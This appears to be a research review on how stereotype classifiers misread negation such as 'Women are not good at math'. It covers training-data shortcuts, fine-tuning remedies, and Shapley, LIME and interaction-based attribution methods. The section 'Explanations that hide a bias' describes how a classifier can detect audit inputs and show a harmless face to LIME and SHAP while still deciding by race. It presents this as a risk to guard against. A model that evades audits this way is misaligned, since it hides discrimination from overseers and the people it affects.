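A classifier can misread "Women are not good at math" in two opposite ways. It can ignore "not" and treat the sentence like "Women are good at math", or it can treat "not" as a sign that the sentence opposes a stereotype. Either mistake leads to the label "anti-stereotype". A classifier might ignore "not" because its underlying language model handles negation poorly, and it might rely too heavily on "not" because of how people wrote its training sentences. The evidence for both explanations comes mostly from other tasks. Different training data helps in those tasks, but the gains don't always extend to new kinds of sentences.

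### How negation gets into the training data

Writers can quickly produce an anti-stereotype by adding "not" to a stereotype. One of StereoSet's anti-stereotypes about Afghanistan is "It's not entirely a war torn country." Another, written in response to the idea that males act as if they own everything, is "But we don't really know if they think that", which casts doubt on the belief without making an alternative claim. Shejole and Bhattacharyya left both sentences out of StereoDetect. The MGSD dataset includes StereoSet's sentences without this filtering, so classifiers trained on it probably learned from examples like these.

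StereoDetect includes negated anti-stereotypes, such as "Bengalis are not artistic at all" and "Males are weak and can't pick anything up." Its neutral class may also contain negation, because it includes false statements written by GPT-4o. However, the one example in Shejole and Bhattacharyya's prompt uses only substitutions, such as turning landlocked Afghanistan into a coastal country, so GPT-4o may have written few neutral sentences with "not".

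The paper's example stereotypes from StereoDetect, such as "Software developers are nerdy", contain no negation. If the whole dataset follows this pattern, a classifier could learn that "not" means "no stereotype". The training set has 1,226 anti-stereotypes and 1,242 stereotypes. Suppose, hypothetically, that "not" appears in 100 of the anti-stereotypes and 10 of the stereotypes. A classifier that chose "anti-stereotype" over "stereotype" whenever it saw "not" would be right in 100 of these 110 cases (91%) without working out what "not" applies to. It would also mislabel "Women are not good at math", and StereoDetect would do little to correct this error because women in general aren't among its target groups.

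This is only a hypothesis. Shejole and Bhattacharyya don't report how many sentences under each label contain a negating word, although anyone with the dataset could count them. The shortcut may also be uncommon. CrowS-Pairs, which MGSD also includes, has negated stereotypes such as "Women don't know how to drive", so negation appears there in both stereotypes and anti-stereotypes. Many anti-stereotypes contain no negation. Pujari and colleagues describe how writers for StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs flipped the group or the trait instead, which produced contrived sentences such as "He is an Arab. Must be a pacifist." If nearly all anti-stereotypes were like this, "not" would be too rare to work as a shortcut, but a classifier would also have few examples of how "not" changes a sentence's meaning.

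The three classifiers' labels for "Not all Muslims are violent" don't settle the question either. The two older classifiers label it "stereotype", the opposite of what the shortcut would produce. The StereoDetect classifier labels it "neutral", which fits both the shortcut and a correct reading.

### A documented case: natural language inference

Researchers have found a very similar shortcut in natural language inference. In this task, a program decides whether a second sentence must be true given the first (entailment), can't be true (contradiction) or might be true (neutral). For the large datasets SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers received a first sentence and wrote a second one for each label. For a sentence about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker's contradiction was that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks".

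Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, measured how strongly each word $w$ goes with each label $c$, using pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

The value is positive if the word appears under that label more often than it would by chance. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were among the strongest signs of contradiction, and "no" appeared in 7.6% of MultiNLI's contradictions. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, found that "Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in SNLI's training data, always in a contradiction.

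Such clues matter because programs can use them to skip the actual task. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier that saw only the second sentence, so it couldn't compare the two. It still got 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI right, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label. They then tested three stronger programs that saw both sentences. The best one on SNLI was right on 93.4% of the items the simple classifier had solved but only 72.7% of the rest. Negation explains just part of this, since even the most telling words were fairly rare and sentence length was also a clue.

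The shortcut depends on who writes the training sentences and how. In *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset, the three words most typical of contradictions written by lay people were all negations, while for experts, only one of the top three was. *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2018) describes a dataset built from questions with right and wrong answers instead of sentences written specifically for it. In that dataset, negating words didn't signal that one sentence failed to follow from another.

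The parallel with stereotypes is close, because people who write anti-stereotypes also have to contradict something. A stereotype classifier may be even more likely to rely on such clues than a natural language inference program, which receives the sentence being contradicted. The stereotype classifier receives only "Bengalis are not artistic at all" and must have learned elsewhere what people believe about Bengalis.

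### Does the underlying language model take account of "not"?

Even perfectly balanced training data might not be enough if negation barely affects the language model's output. Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý (2023), in *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures*, tested this with sentence pairs from CrowS-Pairs, such as "Women are weak" and "Men are weak". The CrowS-Pairs score compares the probabilities a model assigns to the words that the two sentences share. A positive score means that these words are more probable in the sentence about the stereotyped group, here women. If the stereotype causes this difference, it should disappear for "Women aren't weak" and "Men aren't weak".

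They reversed 66 gender items by negation. In 65 items, they instead swapped the attribute so that the stereotype no longer applied, for example by changing "can't drive" to "can't cook". The table gives the average scores of four models with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Before negation | After negation | Before attribute swap | After attribute swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.32 ± 0.33 | 0.28 ± 0.37 | 0.26 ± 0.38 | 0.034 ± 0.40 |
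| BERT | 0.49 ± 0.32 | 0.63 ± 0.33 | 0.70 ± 0.35 | 0.42 ± 0.38 |
| DistilBERT | 0.45 ± 0.36 | 0.51 ± 0.39 | 0.45 ± 0.40 | 0.39 ± 0.49 |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.099 ± 0.35 | 0.33 ± 0.27 | 0.20 ± 0.23 | 0.27 ± 0.29 |

RoBERTa's average score barely changed after negation but fell close to zero after the attribute swap. In the other five models that Pikuliak and colleagues tested, the average rose after negation, when it should have fallen. RoBERTa's scores for individual items before and after negation had a correlation of 0.87, so items that scored high before negation mostly scored high after it.

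But the intervals are very wide. Because each item appears both before and after the change, the correlations give an estimated interval for the change itself. For RoBERTa, the estimated fall is about 0.04 ± 0.18 after negation and 0.23 ± 0.27 after the attribute swap. Neither is clearly different from zero, so the experiment doesn't establish that swapping the attribute works better than negating it.

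An unchanged score also doesn't prove that a model ignored "not". The correlation was high (0.76) even when the attribute changed, which suggests much of the score has nothing to do with the stereotype. A model might assign "women" a higher probability than "men" in any sentence about weakness, much as Llama-3.1-8B favoured "girls" over "boys" for both "good at math" and "bad at math". Some edits also removed a negation or used an opposite, as when "Women don't know how to drive" became "Women know how to drive". The result therefore fits the idea that small models handle "not" badly, but is weak evidence on its own.

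Better evidence for that idea came earlier, in 2020, when Kassner and Schütze, whom Pikuliak and colleagues cite, showed that models such as BERT often fill the gap in "Birds cannot ___" with the same word as in "Birds can ___". According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), Truong and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models could be even less sensitive to negation, and that only training them to follow instructions reduced the problem.

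### Negation in current models

Newer models still make this kind of mistake. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models ordinary questions and then negated versions, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", where any city but Madrid would be correct. For questions a model had first answered correctly, they counted how often it gave the same answer to the negated version. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did so 52% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%. Rates across all eight models ranged from 37% to 71%.

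These questions are odd and could reasonably be taken for typing errors, so the rates probably overstate how often a model would misread "not" in ordinary text. Generating a wrong answer on purpose is also a different task from labelling a sentence, and four recent models made few errors overall on HateCheck's hate speech tests. *Not What You Meant* (2026) tested negation in rule-based problems whose answers depend on how one interprets "not". Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol defaulted to the same interpretation, which would be unlikely if they were ignoring the word.

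Performance also depends on the model and the type of sentence. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* cites a 2026 audit by Elkins and Chun in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% under compound negation. Results for one leading model therefore may not hold for the smaller models that developers usually fine-tune as classifiers.

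Yoon and colleagues also examined the inner workings of several smaller models, mainly Google's Gemma 3-12B, to find out why they fail. The effect of "not" first reaches the words that specify the type of answer, such as "the capital of". It then reaches the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, and there it weakens the retrieval of "Madrid" and strengthens a likely alternative, such as "Paris". The model doesn't first identify Madrid as the capital and then rule it out. If the link between Spain and Madrid is strong enough, the model still answers "Madrid". In one part of the network, attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model succeeded, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeated its answer.

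So in these failures "not" had an effect, but it was too weak. Something similar might happen in a stereotype classifier. If its training has linked "Muslims" and "violent" very strongly with the stereotype label, "not" could lower the probability of that label, but not enough to change the classification. That would explain why two classifiers called "Not all Muslims are violent" a stereotype, but nobody has tested this explanation on them.

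### Training on minimally edited pairs

Gururangan and colleagues warn that deleting the examples from which a classifier learns a shortcut can create a new one. For example, deleting every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed sentences, so a classifier can learn that "no" rules out contradiction. They suggest balancing such words across the labels instead.

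Román Jaimes did this for SNLI with pairs of examples that differ in one detail. A language model edited the first sentence just enough to change the correct label, while the second sentence, which contains the telltale phrase, stayed the same. Two models checked the result. Each phrase then appeared equally often with conflicting labels, so a model could no longer infer the label from the phrase alone. Román Jaimes trained a small model, ELECTRA-Small, on 14,631 original examples, their edited partners, and an equal number of ordinary SNLI examples, with a different set of ordinary examples in each round of training.

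The share of test pairs in which the model got both versions right rose from 63.5% to 81.0%, while its accuracy on ordinary SNLI data fell from 89.4% to 88.4%. The gain may be smaller on other sentences, because the test pairs came from the same procedure as the training pairs. The gain also covers many phrases besides negations. Only five of the 15 strongest signs of contradiction contained a negating word, and the others included "is sleeping" and "a cat".

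For stereotypes, the equivalent would be to keep the negated attribute and change the group. "Women are not good at math" is a stereotype and "Asians are not good at math" is an anti-stereotype, so a classifier trained on both couldn't label them correctly from "not" alone. It would have to combine the negated attribute with what people believe about each group. Pairs that only add "not" to a stereotype would be much less useful if the label always changed in the same direction, because the classifier would learn to rely on "not", which the pairs were meant to prevent.

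### Training on negation itself

Yoon and colleagues tried to strengthen the effect of "not" directly. For each question, they compared the model's logits, the raw scores behind its probabilities, with and without the negation. They then extended the change in the same direction:

$$\tilde{z} = z + \beta\,(z^{\text{neg}} - z), \qquad \beta \geq 1$$

Here $z$ is the set of logits for the original question and $z^{\text{neg}}$ the set for the negated one. They chose the smallest $\beta$ that put another answer ahead of the original by a certain margin, which was larger if the model had been more confident. Suppose "Madrid" has a logit of 10 and "Paris" 6, and the negation changes these to 8 and 7, so "Madrid" still ranks first. With $\beta = 2$, the targets become 6 and 8, and "Paris" leads by 2. They then trained the model to match these targets, with a penalty for changing its answers to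 ordinary questions.

They trained Gemma 3-12B in this way on one set of factual questions and compared the method with three standard ones. Unlikelihood training penalises the original answer, supervised fine-tuning trains the model on chosen answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to prefer one answer over another. All figures are percentages. The last three columns cover question sets that weren't used in training, except for general ability, which was measured on four standard benchmarks.

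| Method | Changes its answer (trained question set) | Changes its answer (other sets) | New answer is of the right type (other sets) | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 58.1 | 46.9 | 96.6 | 78.0 |
| Yoon and colleagues' method | 96.6 | 85.0 | 97.6 | 77.7 |
| Unlikelihood training | 99.95 | 89.4 | 57.7 | 78.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.8 | 86.5 | 99.1 | 77.0 |
| DPO | 100.0 | 99.2 | 52.6 | 77.4 |

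All four methods also worked well on other kinds of questions, and none did much harm to the model's general ability. But unlikelihood training and DPO often led the model to give the wrong type of answer, such as something other than a city when the question asked for a city. Supervised fine-tuning scored very well, but the model had mostly learned to give the same few answers. When the correct answer to the original question was also the answer the model gave most often to negated questions, fine-tuning reduced its success rate at avoiding that answer from 34.2% to 18.8%, while Yoon and colleagues' method raised it to 40.2%.

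A stereotype classifier could have the same problem. Training on many negated sentences could raise its score on a negation test while teaching it a fixed response to "not", and the test would show this only if it included sentences for which that response is wrong. Yoon and colleagues' method also can't be applied to stereotype labels without changes, because it pushes the model away from its original answer, but negating a neutral sentence about a group often leaves it neutral.

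### Adding data from hate speech detection

Stereotype datasets are small, so researchers have also borrowed data from related tasks. Pujari and colleagues trained BERT on hate speech, offensive language and misogyny data as well as stereotypes. Its macro-F1 on their own test set rose from 61.4 to 65.0 out of 100, and then to 65.7 when a second program selected the most useful examples. Adding only misogyny data lowered the score to 59.9. The researchers didn't test negated sentences separately, so the overall gain could have come from something the tasks share other than negation.

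HateCheck would seem a more promising source, since it contains negated sentences with both hateful and non-hateful labels. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HATECHECK*, first fine-tuned BERT on one of two collections of tweets and then on part of HateCheck. They left out different parts to find out what the model could learn from the rest:

- When they left out one of the 29 skills, accuracy on it improved on average.
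- When they left out one of the seven target groups, accuracy on that group's sentences improved even more.
- When they left out a whole class of related skills, such as both negation tests, accuracy on the missing class didn't improve. It fell slightly, but the change was not statistically significant.

A model therefore probably needs some negated sentences in its training data to get better at them, since training on slurs or threats is unlikely to be enough. It's less clear whether training on one kind of negation helps with the other. When Luz de Araujo and Roth left out negated positive statements, which are hateful, the model still trained on negated hateful statements, which are harmless, such as "No Muslim deserves to die". It could have learned how negation works, or only that "no" signals a harmless sentence, which would make it worse at classifying the statements left out. Their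 averages cover all the skills, so they don't show which happened.

The training also significantly lowered macro-F1 on ordinary tweets for both collections, partly because the model had learned new shortcuts. In HateCheck, for example, text with extra spaces between the letters is always hateful. After training on HateCheck, the model rated a harmless tweet written this way, which asked for a scholarship, as 1.4% likely to be non-hateful, down from 98.5%. Luz de Araujo and Roth had trained the model on the tweets first and then on HateCheck, without mixing the two. Román Jaimes kept ordinary examples in every round of training, and accuracy fell by only one percentage point. A developer who adds negated sentences to a stereotype dataset should therefore probably mix them with the original data.

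## How do attribution methods divide credit between "not" and the attribute?

The best-known attribution methods give each word one number for its share in a classifier's output. This works poorly for "not good", because much of the phrase's effect comes from the interaction between the two words. The Shapley value, which SHAP estimates, splits this interaction equally between them, so a classifier that combines "not" with "good" can get the same word scores as one that reacts to "not" and almost ignores "good". Distinguishing the two classifiers requires measuring the interaction itself, which is the words' combined effect minus the sum of their separate effects.

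### How SHAP scores a word

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. For a text classifier, the players are the words and the winnings are the output. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ words in the sentence, and let $v(S)$ be the output, such as the probability of "stereotype", when only the words in $S$ are visible. The Shapley value of word $i$ is:

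$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The expression in square brackets is the change in the output when word $i$ joins the words in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before $i$. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) describes the same calculation as a random process. If one adds the words one at a time in a random order, the Shapley value of word $i$ is the change in the output when $i$ is added, averaged over all orders. The Shapley values of all the words add up to the output for the full sentence minus the output with every word hidden.

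Most text classifiers can't represent a missing word, so attribution methods replace it with something else, often a special mask token. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress", where masking "never" changes the sentiment score from positive to negative.

A sentence of $n$ words has $2^n$ masked versions. "Women are not good at math" has only 64, so anyone with access to the classifier can run them all and calculate the Shapley values exactly. A sentence of 20 words has over a million, so SHAP has to estimate the values from a sample. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes a common version called Kernel SHAP, which fits a linear model to the outputs for the sampled inputs, using weights from game theory. The model's coefficients are the estimated Shapley values.

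### Two classifiers with the same Shapley values

Suppose two classifiers give the following probabilities of "stereotype" when "not" and "good" are each visible or hidden. The numbers are invented, and the other four words stay visible.

| Input | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Women are ___ ___ at math | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Women are not ___ at math | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| Women are ___ good at math | 0.1 | 0.45 |
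| Women are not good at math | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Both classifiers label the full sentence correctly. With two words there are only two orders, so each Shapley value is the average of two changes. For classifier A:

$$\phi_{\text{not}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.5 - 0.4) + (0.9 - 0.1)\bigr] = 0.45$$

$$\phi_{\text{good}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.1 - 0.4) + (0.9 - 0.5)\bigr] = 0.05$$

For classifier B:

$$\phi_{\text{not}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.85 - 0.4) + (0.9 - 0.45)\bigr] = 0.45$$

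$$\phi_{\text{good}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.45 - 0.4) + (0.9 - 0.85)\bigr] = 0.05$$

The two classifiers have identical attribution values but work differently. In classifier A, "good" lowers the probability by 0.3 when "not" is hidden and raises it by 0.4 when "not" is visible, as it should if the classifier combines the two words. In classifier B, "not" adds 0.45 and "good" adds 0.05 whether or not the other word is visible. Classifier B uses "not" as a shortcut and would probably also label "Women are not bad at math" a stereotype.

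The interaction separates them:

$$I = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{not}) - v(\text{good}) + v(\text{neither})$$

For classifier A this is 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.7, and for classifier B it is 0.9 − 0.85 − 0.45 + 0.4 = 0.

The interaction also explains why the Shapley values match. In classifier A, "not" on its own adds 0.1, "good" on its own subtracts 0.3, and the pair adds a further 0.7. The Shapley value gives each word half of that 0.7, so "not" gets 0.1 + 0.35 = 0.45 and "good" gets −0.3 + 0.35 = 0.05. The score for "good" is low because two large effects nearly cancel, so it doesn't show that classifier A doesn't use the word.

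If we predict classifier A's output for the masked sentences by adding its Shapley values to 0.4, we get 0.85 when only "not" is visible and 0.45 when only "good" is visible. These are classifier B's probabilities, so the SHAP explanation of classifier A exactly describes classifier B.

The size of an interaction depends on the scale of the output. If we convert the probabilities to log-odds, the interaction is about 3.99 for classifier A and 0.26 for classifier B. Classifier A's interaction is still much larger, but classifier B's is no longer zero, so a small interaction isn't good evidence that a classifier combines the words.

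This problem also affects real classifiers. In *Ben-Misandry*, Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect hostility towards men in Bengali comments, with one class for stereotypes and objectification. They applied SHAP to a comment from another class, which the classifier had labelled with 0.989 confidence. The word for "custody", which was the most typical word of that class in the dataset, scored highest. LIME, another attribution method, gave the same top words. Nipu and colleagues warn that this agreement can't rule out shortcuts, because GPT-4.1 wrote all the comments and may have used a narrow vocabulary for each class.

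### What LIME and integrated gradients do with "not"

LIME makes altered copies of an input, runs the classifier on them, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. If all four versions in the example had equal weight, LIME would give "not" 0.45 and "good" 0.05 for both classifiers. Only the quality of the fit would distinguish the classifiers, because the linear model would match classifier B's probabilities exactly but miss each of classifier A's by 0.175.

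Giving more weight to the copies near the full sentence changes classifier A's scores. In the extreme case where the copy with both words hidden gets zero weight, "not" gets 0.8 and "good" gets 0.4, while classifier B's scores stay the same. LIME can therefore give the two classifiers different scores. But a reader couldn't tell from 0.8 and 0.4 alone that "good" lowers the probability when it appears without "not".

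Integrated gradients uses the network's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, give the formula as:

$$\phi_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $x$ is the real input and $x'$ is a baseline, such as a blank input. For each word, the method adds up the output's sensitivity to that word along a straight line from $x'$ to $x$.

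To apply this to classifier A, we need outputs for words that are only partly present. Let $a$ and $b$ be the degrees to which "not" and "good" are present, from 0 to 1. The simplest smooth function through the four probabilities is $f(a,b) = 0.4 + 0.1a - 0.3b + 0.7ab$. Along the straight line, both words are present to the same degree $\alpha$, so the scores are:

$$\phi_{\text{not}} = \int_0^1 (0.1 + 0.7\alpha)\,d\alpha = 0.45 \qquad \phi_{\text{good}} = \int_0^1 (-0.3 + 0.7\alpha)\,d\alpha = 0.05$$

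Integrated gradients also splits the interaction equally here and gives classifier B the same scores. A real network would not follow such a simple function, so its integrated gradients scores could differ from the Shapley values, but each word would still get only one number.

### Measuring interactions in a whole sentence

Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that negation should show up as an interaction between the negating word and the word it modifies, and that a network without a detectable interaction needs fixing. In a full sentence, though, the size of the interaction can depend on which other words are visible. Let $\delta_{ij}(S)$ be the interaction between words $i$ and $j$ when the words in $S$ are also visible. The Shapley interaction index, which Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, describe as a direct extension of the Shapley value, is a weighted average over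 all possible sets $S$:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\delta_{ij}(S)$$

Two later indices use different weights. In the Shapley-Taylor index of Dhamdhere and colleagues, the scores for single words and pairs always add up to the total change in the output, which the Shapley interaction index doesn't guarantee. *Faith-Shap* (2022) keeps this property and uses the scores that best predict the outputs for all masked versions of the input.

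When only "not" and "good" can be hidden, all three indices give 0.7 for classifier A and 0 for classifier B. They diverge when other words, here "Women" and "math", can be hidden too. A good stereotype classifier has little reason to react to "___ are not good at ___", so suppose the interaction between "not" and "good" is 0.7 when both of the other words are visible and zero otherwise. The Shapley interaction index is then about 0.23, Faith-Shap 0.21 and Shapley-Taylor 0.12. All three understate the classifier's sensitivity to the combination in the actual sentence. For this question, it seems better to keep "Women" and "math" visible and hide only "not" and "good", which takes four runs of the classifier.

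A large interaction doesn't show that the classifier has combined the words correctly, because it could have learned that "not good" signals a stereotype about any group. One check is to repeat the calculation for "Asians are not good at math", where "not" should have the reverse effect on the label. A correct classifier should have a positive interaction for women and a negative one for Asians, while a classifier that had only memorised "not good" would have a positive interaction for both.

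### What these methods find in negated phrases

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, used negation as a test of their method, contextual decomposition. They developed it for LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that reads a sentence word by word and updates an internal state. The method splits this state into two parts at every step. One part comes only from a chosen phrase, and the other involves the rest of the sentence in some way. At the end, the first part gives the phrase a score. The negation interaction is the score of the whole phrase minus the scores of the negating word and the words it negates:

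$$I = \text{score}(\text{not bad}) - \text{score}(\text{not}) - \text{score}(\text{bad})$$

Murdoch and colleagues tested the method on film reviews in which people had rated individual phrases as well as whole reviews. Their LSTM classified 87.2% of the reviews correctly. They compared phrases that negation makes positive, such as "isn't a bad film", with phrases that it makes negative, such as "isn't very interesting". The interaction scores for the two groups were clearly separate. A simpler method, which removes words and records the change in the output, gave scores that overlapped around zero and so missed many of the negations. They show this result in a graph of the score distributions but don't give an error rate.

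They do give figures for a related problem, in which a long phrase has the opposite sentiment from the rest of the review. Integrated gradients scored 87% of the positive phrases as negative. Contextual decomposition scored 0.74 and integrated gradients 0.33 on a scale from 0 (no separation between positive and negative phrases) to 1 (complete separation). Adding up word scores can therefore misrepresent a phrase, even when the method does reasonably well on single words. The main drawback of contextual decomposition is that its original form depends on the internal structure of LSTMs, whereas most current stereotype classifiers are transformers.

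Janizek and colleagues designed Integrated Hessians to work with any neural network. The method applies integrated gradients twice, first to score each word and then to measure how much every other word contributes to that score. They used it to compare two classifiers on "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a small transformer, labelled the sentence positive with 98.2% confidence, and a convolutional network, which detects short patterns of words, labelled it negative with 97.6% confidence. In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction, although "bad" was negative by itself. The convolutional network had mostly negative interactions, such as "movie" with "not" and "movie" with "bad". This contrast comes from only one sentence, but it fits the classifiers' accuracy on other reviews, which was about 91% for DistilBERT and 82% for the convolutional network.

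*Faith-Shap* compares several methods on a BERT classifier and a review that begins "I have Never forgot this movie". Its own index gives "Never" a score of −0.163 and "forgot" −0.254, but the pair gets +0.818. Splitting the pair's score equally would make both words positive. Kang and colleagues describe the same distortion in "never fails to impress", where methods that score single words treat "never" and "fails" as positive. The other methods in the comparison gave different scores for "Never" and "forgot":

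| Method | Interaction between "Never" and "forgot" |
|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 0.818 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 1.077 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1.166 |
| Integrated Hessians | Not among the 15 largest scores |

The three Shapley-based indices all rank this pair first. Integrated Hessians gave its largest score, 1.796, to the word "this" interacting with itself, so its success on "not bad" doesn't extend to every negation. The methods also use different scales, so a score of 0.2 from one and 0.7 from another might describe the same behaviour. For the simple smooth version of classifier A, Integrated Hessians gives an interaction of 0.175 in each direction, while the Shapley-based indices give 0.7.

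In a film review, Fumagalli and colleagues found strong positive interactions between "is" and "not" and between "not" and "bad". Their method, SHAP-IQ, estimates all the interaction scores from the same set of classifier runs. They tested it on 14-word reviews, each of which has 16,384 masked versions, few enough to calculate the exact scores and check the estimates against them.

### Longer texts

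A stereotype can also appear in a long social media post or news article, where older interaction methods become impractical. Kang and colleagues say those methods are limited to about 20 inputs, and they developed SPEX to handle about 1,000. SPEX assumes that only a few combinations of words matter much. It uses a technique from error-correcting codes to choose which words to mask, so it can find the important combinations without testing every one. In "never fails to impress", it identifies the double negative "never fails".

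SPEX still needs about 20,000 runs of the model for 100 words. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced that number about tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large group of words interacts strongly, smaller groups within it usually do too. Their method runs the model on a sample of masked texts, trains a set of decision trees to imitate the outputs, and reads the interactions from the trees. On film reviews of 256 to 512 words, about 200 terms were enough to reproduce the trees' predictions. They also cite earlier results in which SHAP values predicted the outputs for masked texts worse than guessing the average.

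*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) supports the assumption that few combinations matter. In its tests on language models, a small fraction of interactions were large and most were close to zero. It also notes that researchers can reduce the number of combinations by treating a whole phrase or sentence as one input. For negation, the grouping has to keep "not" separate from the attribute, because if "not good" is a single input, the method can't show how the two words combine.

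An interaction can also cause an error. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a changed version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the people on the track. The model answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the two uses of "trolley". SPEX found a joint effect of both uses of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the problem. SPEX might also reveal when a stereotype classifier links "Muslims" and "violent" too strongly.

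### How the choice of mask changes the scores

All masking methods rely on the classifier's output for incomplete sentences, which researchers create in different ways. Kang and colleagues replace the word with a mask token. *SVARM-IQ* (2024) deletes the word. Dhamdhere and colleagues list other options, including a vector of zeros, a word outside the vocabulary and an average of the values in the training data.

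Deleting "not" from "Women are not good at math" leaves an ordinary sentence with the opposite meaning. Deleting "good" leaves "Women are not at math", which is odd and, if it means anything, is about where women are. A mask token keeps the gap visible, but BERT and similar models were trained partly to predict masked words, so they might process "Women are not ___ at math" as if the gap held a word like "good". If that raised classifier A's probability for the masked sentence from 0.5 to 0.8, its measured interaction would fall from 0.7 to 0.4, although its handling of the full sentence would be unchanged. Comparing results across several kinds of mask would show whether this matters for a particular classifier.

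Integrated gradients has a similar problem with its baseline. Murdoch and colleagues had to experiment at length and consult the method's creators before they got reasonable scores. They used a row of full stops as the baseline and rescaled the scores for each review. Even then, numerical problems made the results unusable for about 6% of the reviews in one dataset.

### Explanations that hide a bias

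Because altered inputs look different from real ones, someone can build a classifier that appears unbiased only when an attribution method is testing it. Slack and colleagues demonstrated this with data on 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. Their classifier predicted reoffending from race alone, but a second program detected altered inputs and sent them to another classifier, which used an invented feature unrelated to race.

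LIME ranked the invented feature first for every defendant in the test set. SHAP was harder to fool, but it no longer ranked race first for 84% of the defendants. This figure fell to 67% when the harmless classifier used two invented features instead of one. On real inputs, the disguised classifier made the same predictions as the racist one 100% of the time in the version built to fool LIME and 91% of the time in the one built to fool SHAP.

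These experiments used tables of personal data, but the same trick might be easier with text, since the classifier can use the mask token to tell that an input isn't an ordinary sentence. Interaction scores calculated from masked sentences would also be vulnerable. Janizek and colleagues think their own method can probably be manipulated too, although it uses gradients. This matters most when a company supplies both the classifier and the evidence that it is fair. A researcher who trains a classifier and then runs SHAP on it doesn't have to worry about deliberate manipulation, but still has to consider how the classifier responds to unnatural inputs.

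### Following "not" through the network

Masking shows which words affect the output together, but not where in the network they combine. Researchers can study this with activation patching. They run a model on two sentences, copy some of its internal vectors from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes. For example, they could use "Women are not good at math" and "Women are very good at math", which have the same number of words. If copying the vector for "good" from the first sentence into the second raises the probability of "stereotype", that vector must carry some of the effect of "not", since the word "good" is the same in both sentences.

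If the copied vector had no effect, the classifier might be using "not" as a shortcut, or it might combine the two words somewhere else, such as in the vector it uses for the final label. Researchers would have to copy vectors from several places and layers to find out. Both inputs are complete sentences, which avoids the problem of masks, but a copied vector can still put the network into a state that no real sentence would produce.

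Looking inside a model can also show that "not" has an effect too weak to change the answer, as Yoon and colleagues found in Gemma 3-12B. Interaction methods can help by treating parts of the network as the inputs. Butler and colleagues did this with attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between words. They removed different combinations of heads from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while it answered general knowledge questions. Interactions between heads in the same layer mattered more in deeper layers, and accounting for interactions let them remove more heads than scoring each head separately did. The questions weren't chosen to test negation, but the same procedure on sentences with and without "not" could identify heads that matter only when a sentence is negated.

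## What does the SHAP analysis of "Women are not good at math" show?

The SHAP analysis suggests that "not" pushes the classifier's output towards the wrong label for this sentence. "Not", "good", "at" and "math" all push it towards "anti-stereotype", which Shejole and Bhattacharyya present as evidence that their classifier handles negation correctly. By their own definition, though, "Women are not good at math" is a stereotype.

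### The word scores

Shejole and Bhattacharyya ran SHAP on the classifier they had fine-tuned on StereoDetect. It gives each sentence five probabilities, one per label, so SHAP can produce five sets of word scores, and the same word can raise one label's probability while lowering another's. They describe the scores for three short sentences about groups as follows:

| Sentence | Label | Words reported as raising its probability | Words reported as lowering it |
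|---|---|---|---|
| Mothers are caring | Stereotype | Mothers, are, caring | None |
| Mothers are caring | Anti-stereotype | None | caring |
| Gentlemen are dumb | Stereotype | None | dumb |
| Gentlemen are dumb | Anti-stereotype | Gentlemen, are, dumb | None |
| Women are not good at math | Stereotype | None | not, good, at, math |
| Women are not good at math | Anti-stereotype | Women, are, not, good, at, math | None |

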